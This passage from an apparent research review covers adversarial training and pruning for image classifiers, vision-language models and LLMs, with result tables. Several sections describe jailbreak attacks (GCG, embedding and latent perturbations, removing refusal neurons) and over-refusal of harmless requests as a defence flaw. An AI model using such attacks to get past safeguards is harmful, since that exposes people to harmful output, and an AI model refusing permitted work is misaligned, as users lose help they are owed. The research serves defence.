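Teymourian and colleagues found an earlier warning sign that takes almost no extra computation to check. They compare the gradient for the image before the attack step with the gradient after it. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point in the same direction. In one run, the agreement between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before PGD accuracy did.

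Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to set the step size. For a budget of 8/255, it is

**step size = min( 16/255, 0.02 / (1 − v) )**

Here v is a running average, over earlier batches, of how much of the original slope remains after the step. If the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1 and SORA takes the largest step. The step is 0.04 (about 10/255) at v = 0.5 and about 5/255 at v = 0. Each pixel value gets its own random step between zero and the size set by v, so the network trains on many different distances.

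The table compares clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST (small medical images) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise, and AAER penalises attacks that lower the loss instead of raising it.

| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step | 36.5 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 / 1.9 | 49.4 / 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 / 1.9 | 48.3 / 17.2 |
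| SORA | 84.9 / 35.5 | 57.3 / 18.6 |

N-FGSM and AAER avoid the failure on common datasets such as CIFAR-10 but not on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues gave every method one fixed configuration. They also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the common datasets. Such searches can use up the time a fast method saves, since five runs at two units per epoch take almost as much computation as one run with ten-step PGD.

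*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle for fast training, and its cause is still under study. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to single-step attacks exploring too few directions. The paper also reports that limiting the size of the weights helps only partly, since the failure can return at any point. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) points to gradual changes in the weights instead.

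For the three-step pruning schedule, a single-step attack saves more computation than sparse hardware would. Single-step training takes two units per epoch, or 440 over 220 epochs, even if no weights are skipped, while ten-step PGD takes 1,430 on ideal hardware. Piras and colleagues already used fast adversarial training to fine-tune their pruned ImageNet networks. PGD is the safer choice if the final network has to be as robust as possible, since it was 4.6 points ahead in the comparison by Wong and colleagues. Single-step training also needs a PGD check after every epoch and an AutoAttack test at the end, because PGD alone can overestimate robustness. For SORA on PathMNIST, ten-step PGD gave a robust accuracy about ten points higher than AutoAttack did.

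### What more computing buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as the network, the data and the computation grow. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and the networks saw almost every image only once. The basic formula is

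**loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E**

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The experiments determine the other values. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but each further reduction takes a larger increase. If α were 0.5, halving the first term would take four times as many weights, and halving it again would take sixteen times as many. E is the loss that remains even with unlimited weights and data.

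Better images lower this floor. It was 0.56 for one of the best image generators and 0.48 for hypothetical images that match the real ones perfectly. For good images, the laws imply that the network and the data should grow at about the same rate, each about tenfold for 100 times more computation.

The previous best network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about one point to 71.6%. Their largest run used 500 million images and reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy, a record in 2024.

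The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹, about a billion times less. The exact figures are uncertain because they extrapolate very far from one dataset and one family of networks. The evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger, because the laws also predicted the results of runs that were not used to fit them.

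The limit may be partly due to the test images. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their average accuracy was 90.5%. In some images, the attack had replaced the original object with a clear picture of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid, and excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. The close match between the human result and the predicted limit may be a coincidence, because only three people took part, all from the team.

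Later work also finds that larger networks are more robust, but uses different measures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points when the number of weights grows tenfold. That average covers random perturbations, masks and common corruptions, but not AutoAttack. For text classifiers built on language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that larger models need less adversarial training, relative to their original training, to reach a given level of robustness.

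These laws describe dense networks, so they can't be used to predict the robustness of a sparse network from the number of weights it keeps. But they suggest an alternative to moderate pruning, which is to train a smaller dense network on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss this way with only about 10% more computation. Pruning a dense network to half its size with the usual schedule takes 120% more, and the result may not run any faster. However, the term A / Nᵅ grows as the network shrinks, and below a certain size no amount of data can make up for it. For reductions of 90% or more, the evidence for pruning and sparse training is much stronger.

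## Large vision and language models

Most results on adversarial pruning come from networks with fewer than 20 million weights that sort small photographs into ten classes. Researchers have run only a few tests on full-size photographs and hardly any on transformers, the architecture behind current vision and language models. They have scaled adversarial training without pruning much further, to vision models with a billion weights and language models with several billion.

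### Adversarial pruning on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Piras and colleagues used it to test HARP and HYDRA, with and without S2AP, on a ResNet50 with about 25 million weights. They started from a dense network trained by Zhao and Wressnegger, which had 60.25% clean and 36.82% robust accuracy. They ran the mask search for 10 epochs instead of 20 and fine-tuning for 25 instead of 100, using fast adversarial training. The table shows clean and robust accuracy.

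| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61.48 / 33.01 | 62.42 / 34.60 | 51.36 / 29.71 | 56.16 / 31.11 |
| 90% | 54.93 / 24.05 | 55.00 / 25.61 | 48.11 / 20.13 | 54.92 / 24.23 |
| 95% | 40.74 / 21.12 | 43.85 / 22.07 | 33.29 / 16.43 | 34.19 / 17.93 |
| 99% | 28.65 / 12.92 | 34.18 / 15.75 | 26.07 / 11.40 | 27.47 / 12.67 |

Pruning reduces robust accuracy far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the same group's CIFAR-10 runs, a ResNet18 pruned with HARP lost none of its robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 14% of it at 99%. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 pruned with HARP lost a third at 90% sparsity and almost two thirds at 99%. At 99% sparsity, the ResNet50 still has about 250,000 weights, more than twice as many as the ResNet18, so the larger loss is more likely due to the harder task than to the number of weights. The shorter fine-tuning may also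 have contributed.

On ImageNet, S2AP improved both clean and robust accuracy in all eight comparisons. It added an average of 1.9 points of robust accuracy, compared with 0.7 on CIFAR-10, and every gain exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. But the gains may not come from better masks, because S2AP also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning, and Piras and colleagues report no ImageNet results from before fine-tuning.

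The attack budget is uncertain. Piras and colleagues give 8/255 for all their tests, but 36.8% would be surprisingly high for a ResNet50 at that budget. The best ImageNet checkpoint of Rice and colleagues reached 37.3% at the smaller budget of 4/255, and they tested it with PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. It is safer to compare the figures in this table only with each other.

The search is also slow. Five epochs took 15.1 hours on one GPU without S2AP and 17.1 hours with it. S2AP starts after five epochs, so its full search would take about 32 hours.

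### A small vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens exchange information in its attention layers. Piras and colleagues used HYDRA on CIFAR-10 to prune a small vision transformer with eight layers and about 14 million weights, which splits each image into 64 patches. They pruned all the linear layers except the last, which produces the class scores.

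| Sparsity | Clean, HYDRA | Clean, with S2AP | Robust, HYDRA | Robust, with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.93 | 64.53 | 26.45 | 27.85 |
| 40% | 63.89 | 64.08 | 25.27 | 26.32 |
| 50% | 63.02 | 63.87 | 24.71 | 25.86 |

This test is very limited. The highest sparsity is 50%, and without a result for the dense transformer, the total loss from pruning is unknown. The transformer is also a weak classifier compared with the group's dense ResNet18, which had 81.6% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy on the same images.

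This may be the first experiment with adversarial pruning on a vision transformer. Piras and colleagues call it the first on any transformer, but other researchers had pruned the language model BERT during adversarial training in 2022.

They didn't use HARP because it learns how many weights to keep in each layer, an approach they consider unsuitable for transformers without rethinking the whole method. They don't explain why, but the architecture suggests two reasons. First, attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another by multiplying them, and separate weight matrices produce the two. Weights in the query matrix are only useful if the matching weights in the key matrix remain, so it makes little sense to decide how many to keep in each matrix separately. Second, HARP's main advantage in VGG16 was that it protected the small early layers, through which all the information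 has to pass. This probably matters less in this transformer, because every block has matrices of the same sizes and shortcut connections carry information past each block.

Concentrating weight in a few neurons can make a vision transformer less robust. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that encourages this concentration. At its strongest, the penalty lowered robust accuracy from 38.3% to 11.1% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 82.9%.

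### Adversarial training with a billion weights

Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet models had about 200 million weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on a collection of more than a billion web images. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by splitting training into two stages:

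1. **Long pretraining on small images with weak attacks.** At 112 by 112 pixels, an image has 49 patches instead of the 196 it has at 224 by 224, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. One PGD step instead of three halves the computation again.
2. **Short fine-tuning on full-size images with three-step PGD.**

They tested these savings on ViT-B, a transformer with 87 million weights. Pretraining on small images lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while weakening the attack during pretraining did not lower it. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

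Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to represent matching images and captions as similar lists of numbers. AdvXL keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to match each attacked image with its own caption rather than with the other captions in the batch.

The next table shows how accuracy rises with model size and the amount of data. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger versions of ViT-B, and all the runs also use ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

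| Model | Additional data | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | None | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | None | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | 13 million images, same training length | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | 13 million images, longer training | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | 13 million images, longer training | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | 400 million images | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion images | 83.3 | 68.2 |

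With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy and took more than three times the computation. With more data, the same step added 2.2 points. More varied images helped even when the total number of images seen during training stayed the same. These results agree with the scaling laws for CIFAR-10, which imply that the network and the data should grow together.

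The billion-weight model reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous record for robust accuracy was 59.6%. The model also withstood 70.4% of L2 attacks and 46.7% of L1 attacks, although it hadn't trained on either type. Training took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best model. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much with full-size images and strong attacks throughout.

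A model this large is an obvious candidate for pruning. At 90% sparsity, it would keep about 100 million weights, slightly more than ViT-B. Nobody seems to have tested whether the pruned model would be more robust than a ViT-B trained on the same images.

### Models that combine images and text

Many models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model. An attacker who perturbs the image can make such a model describe things that aren't there or write a message the attacker chose.

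The defence that needs less compute is to fine-tune an existing CLIP encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes FARE, which trains for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step PGD. FARE keeps the fine-tuned encoder's output close to the original encoder's, so the new encoder can replace the original without retraining the language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also starts from an existing encoder and trains each model on two GPUs.

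In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP image encoder adversarially from the start. They used about 5.8 billion image samples, over 2,000 times as many as FARE uses, and training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the encoder reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet, compared with 70.8% and 35.4% for FARE.

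The difference was much larger on a dataset of car models, where the new encoder had 88.0% robust accuracy, compared with 12.7% for FARE. On satellite images, however, the new encoder did worse, with 5.0% compared with 11.1% for FARE. The new encoder is larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison between encoders of the same size. They connected each encoder to LLaVA's 7-billion-weight language model. For some versions, they also perturbed the images during instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests about images. The table shows average caption quality (CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions) and the percentage of questions answered correctly. The attack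 is a strong combination of AutoPGD runs at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL pretraining | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXL pretraining, adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

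Adversarial instruction tuning ruined the model that used the ordinary encoder. Wang and colleagues had seen the same failure in their 2025 experiments. With a robust encoder, the tuning made the model somewhat more robust but slightly reduced its performance on clean inputs. Malik and colleagues found that the tuning worked best when they left the image encoder unchanged at this stage. Updating the encoder too lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

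Weak attacks are as misleading for large vision and language models as they are for small classifiers. FARE's caption score was 39.0 under a single run of AutoPGD, three times its score under the combined attack.

Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to each image can protect a model without adversarial training, even if the attacker expects some noise. But it does not protect against attackers who know the defence fully and adapt to it.

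### Why attacks on words are expensive

An attack on a language model is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Adversarial training needs a new attack for every training example, and finding one in words takes a lot of computation.

PGD changes pixel values in small steps, but a prompt consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. If an attacker adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 to a request, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions.

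Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack, uses gradients to find promising token replacements and then runs the model to test them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack can require hundreds of thousands of runs. R2D2, an earlier training method, uses GCG and updates each attack only once every few training steps, but it still takes a lot of computation.

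### Perturbing embeddings instead

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues attack the model by changing these numbers directly. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, with "cat" at (1.0, 0.2) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6). The attack can replace "cat" with (0.95, 0.25), which is not the embedding of any word. The model can process this input even though no user could type it, and the attacker can use gradients to choose how to change the numbers.

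Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. Use ten gradient steps to change the request's embeddings so that the harmful answer becomes more likely. Each embedding may move by about 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.
3. Update the model so that, with the perturbed embeddings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
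4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

Apart from some limits on the first two terms, the loss is

**−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(useful answer | ordinary request)**

where x is the list of embeddings for the harmful request and δ the perturbation. A variant called CAPO replaces the ordinary conversations with a comparison to the original model, which discourages large changes in behaviour.

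Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion weights against attacks on their embeddings, updating only a small set of added weights. Each training attack took about 128 times less computation than in R2D2, and the whole training run took 299 times less. When they then attacked the models with actual words, the trained models were much more robust to GCG and to two other kinds of jailbreak, and some attacks failed completely. To save computation, they tested only 40 harmful requests, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

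It isn't obvious why training on small changes to embeddings should protect against jailbreaks, which can replace or add whole words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation and adds a penalty to improve the training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that also trains on some attacks on actual words, and reports that it takes about as long as CAT.

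### Robustness and refusals

A language model that refuses every request would score perfectly on robustness but be useless. Robustness scores therefore mean little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests, run the way people use it.

Chat models expect each message in a fixed format, the chat template. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier tests used this template when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. With the template switched on, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that were written in the same style as the harmful ones. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of these requests.

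Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its embeddings. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier versions. One searches for a change that makes the model produce a fixed harmful answer. The other calculates the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, and uses it to shift the activations so that the later layers process harmful requests as harmless. In both, each attack produces only one kind of harmful behaviour, while real jailbreaks may use role play, code or other languages.

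The new method therefore learns several changes at once. It adds each one to an early layer and measures the average shift this causes in a later layer across many harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises the sum of C's singular values. For example, two shifts of length 3 give singular values of 4.24 and 0 if they point in the same direction, but 3 and 3 if they are perpendicular, which raises the sum from 4.24 to 6. The attack thus favours changes that have large effects in different directions. Averaging also rules out changes that push different requests in opposite directions, because the shifts cancel.

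The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these changes and to answer harmless ones as it did before. Chen and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights against seven kinds of jailbreak. They report substantially better robustness without excessive refusals or a loss of general ability. Many of their harmless test requests closely resembled harmful ones, which made the test more demanding than one with only plainly harmless requests.

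### Pruning a language model during adversarial training

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) presents the method for language models that is most similar to Robust Bird. The method adapts a pretrained BERT, an older and much smaller model than today's chatbots, to a task in two stages. It first trains the model adversarially for a short time and removes the attention heads and neurons that contribute least to accuracy and robustness. Each attention head is a part of an attention layer that compares tokens in its own way. The method then fine-tunes the smaller network for the rest of the schedule.

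The early-bird method works because the pattern of important heads and neurons settles early in adversarial training. Robust Bird is based on a similar observation, but it searches for its mask without attacks and removes individual weights. The early-bird method removes whole heads and neurons, so the rest of the training can run faster on ordinary GPUs. The method defends against small changes to a text that make a classifier give the wrong label, but it may not protect a chatbot against jailbreaks.

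### Pruning for safety

Two methods from 2026 prune much larger language models to make them safer. Both take safety into account when choosing which weights to remove, unlike ordinary pruning followed by a safety test. Neither uses a worst-case attack to choose the mask, so they are not adversarial pruning in the strict sense.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, remove weights that seem to contribute to harmful answers:

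1. Collect safe and unsafe answers from the model itself.
2. For each weight, multiply its size by the strength of its input while the model writes the unsafe answers. Do the same for the safe answers and divide the first result by the second.
3. Find the part of the network with the highest scores and remove 10% of its weights.
4. Repeat until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone.

If an input has a strength of 8 in unsafe answers and 2 in safe ones, a weight of 0.5 on that input scores 4.0/1.0 = 4, and a weight of 0.1 also scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. The size of the weight almost cancels out, so the score mainly reflects how much more active the input is when the model writes unsafe answers.

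Beam search, the most careful version of the search, keeps several partly pruned models at each step and continues with the best ones. The table compares the resulting models with the originals and, for Mistral-7B, with three alternatives. Circuit breaking fine-tunes the model to disrupt its internal activations on harmful requests. Usefulness is scored out of 10.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers, % | Harmless requests refused, % | Usefulness |
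|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breaking | 0.0 | 100 | 8.16 |
| Mistral-7B, safety instructions in the prompt | 0.0 | 59.7 | 7.33 |
| Mistral-7B, 3% pruned in one pass | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Mistral-7B, pruned with beam search | 1.2 | 46.0 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B), original | 24.2 | 17.7 | 8.78 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B), pruned with beam search | 4.3 | 25.3 | 7.67 |
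| Mistral-Small (23B), original | 15.8 | 16.3 | 8.90 |
| Mistral-Small (23B), pruned with beam search | 3.8 | 24.3 | 8.06 |

Pruning removed most unsafe answers but doubled refusals of harmless requests in Mistral-7B. In the two larger models, these refusals rose by only about eight points. The circuit-breaking model refused every harmless request in one test and still had a higher usefulness score than the original, so a general usefulness test can miss such refusals.

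Si and colleagues report that pruning also lowered the success rates of several jailbreak attacks. But removing 3% of the weights barely shrinks a model, and the pruned Mistral-7B ran no faster in their measurements.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani, 2026) removes the opposite kind of neuron. A model's refusals can depend on a small number of neurons, so anyone who has the weights can remove them to make the model answer harmful requests. The method gradually removes such neurons during fine-tuning, while further training on preferred and rejected answers teaches the rest of the model to refuse. The resulting models are substantially more robust to attacks that remove neurons. Across four models from three companies, the method reduced the success rate of some attacks, including jailbreaks that use only prompts, by up to 90%, and left general abilities largely intact.

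The two methods are compatible, since one removes weights that support unsafe answers and the other spreads the support for safe answers across more of the network. Dashtbani's starting point also suggests a risk in pruning a language model just to save memory. If a few neurons are responsible for refusals, a mask chosen to preserve general ability might remove them by accident.

### How far this is from the largest models

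Mistral-Small, with 23 billion weights, appears to be the largest language model pruned with a published safety method. No one seems to have published a test of an adversarial or safety-based pruning method at the scale of current leading models, although companies may have done such work privately.

Memory is one obstacle, because HYDRA and HARP need a score and a gradient for every weight, including the removed ones. At 32 bits each, the scores and gradients for 23 billion weights would take up 184 gigabytes, on top of the memory needed for the model and the attack. Si and colleagues avoid this by calculating their scores without gradients, and needed only 18 gigabytes to prune Mistral-7B. Attacks on embeddings take far less computation than attacks on words and could supply an adversarial loss for choosing among partly pruned models like theirs, but nobody seems to have published a method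 that does this.
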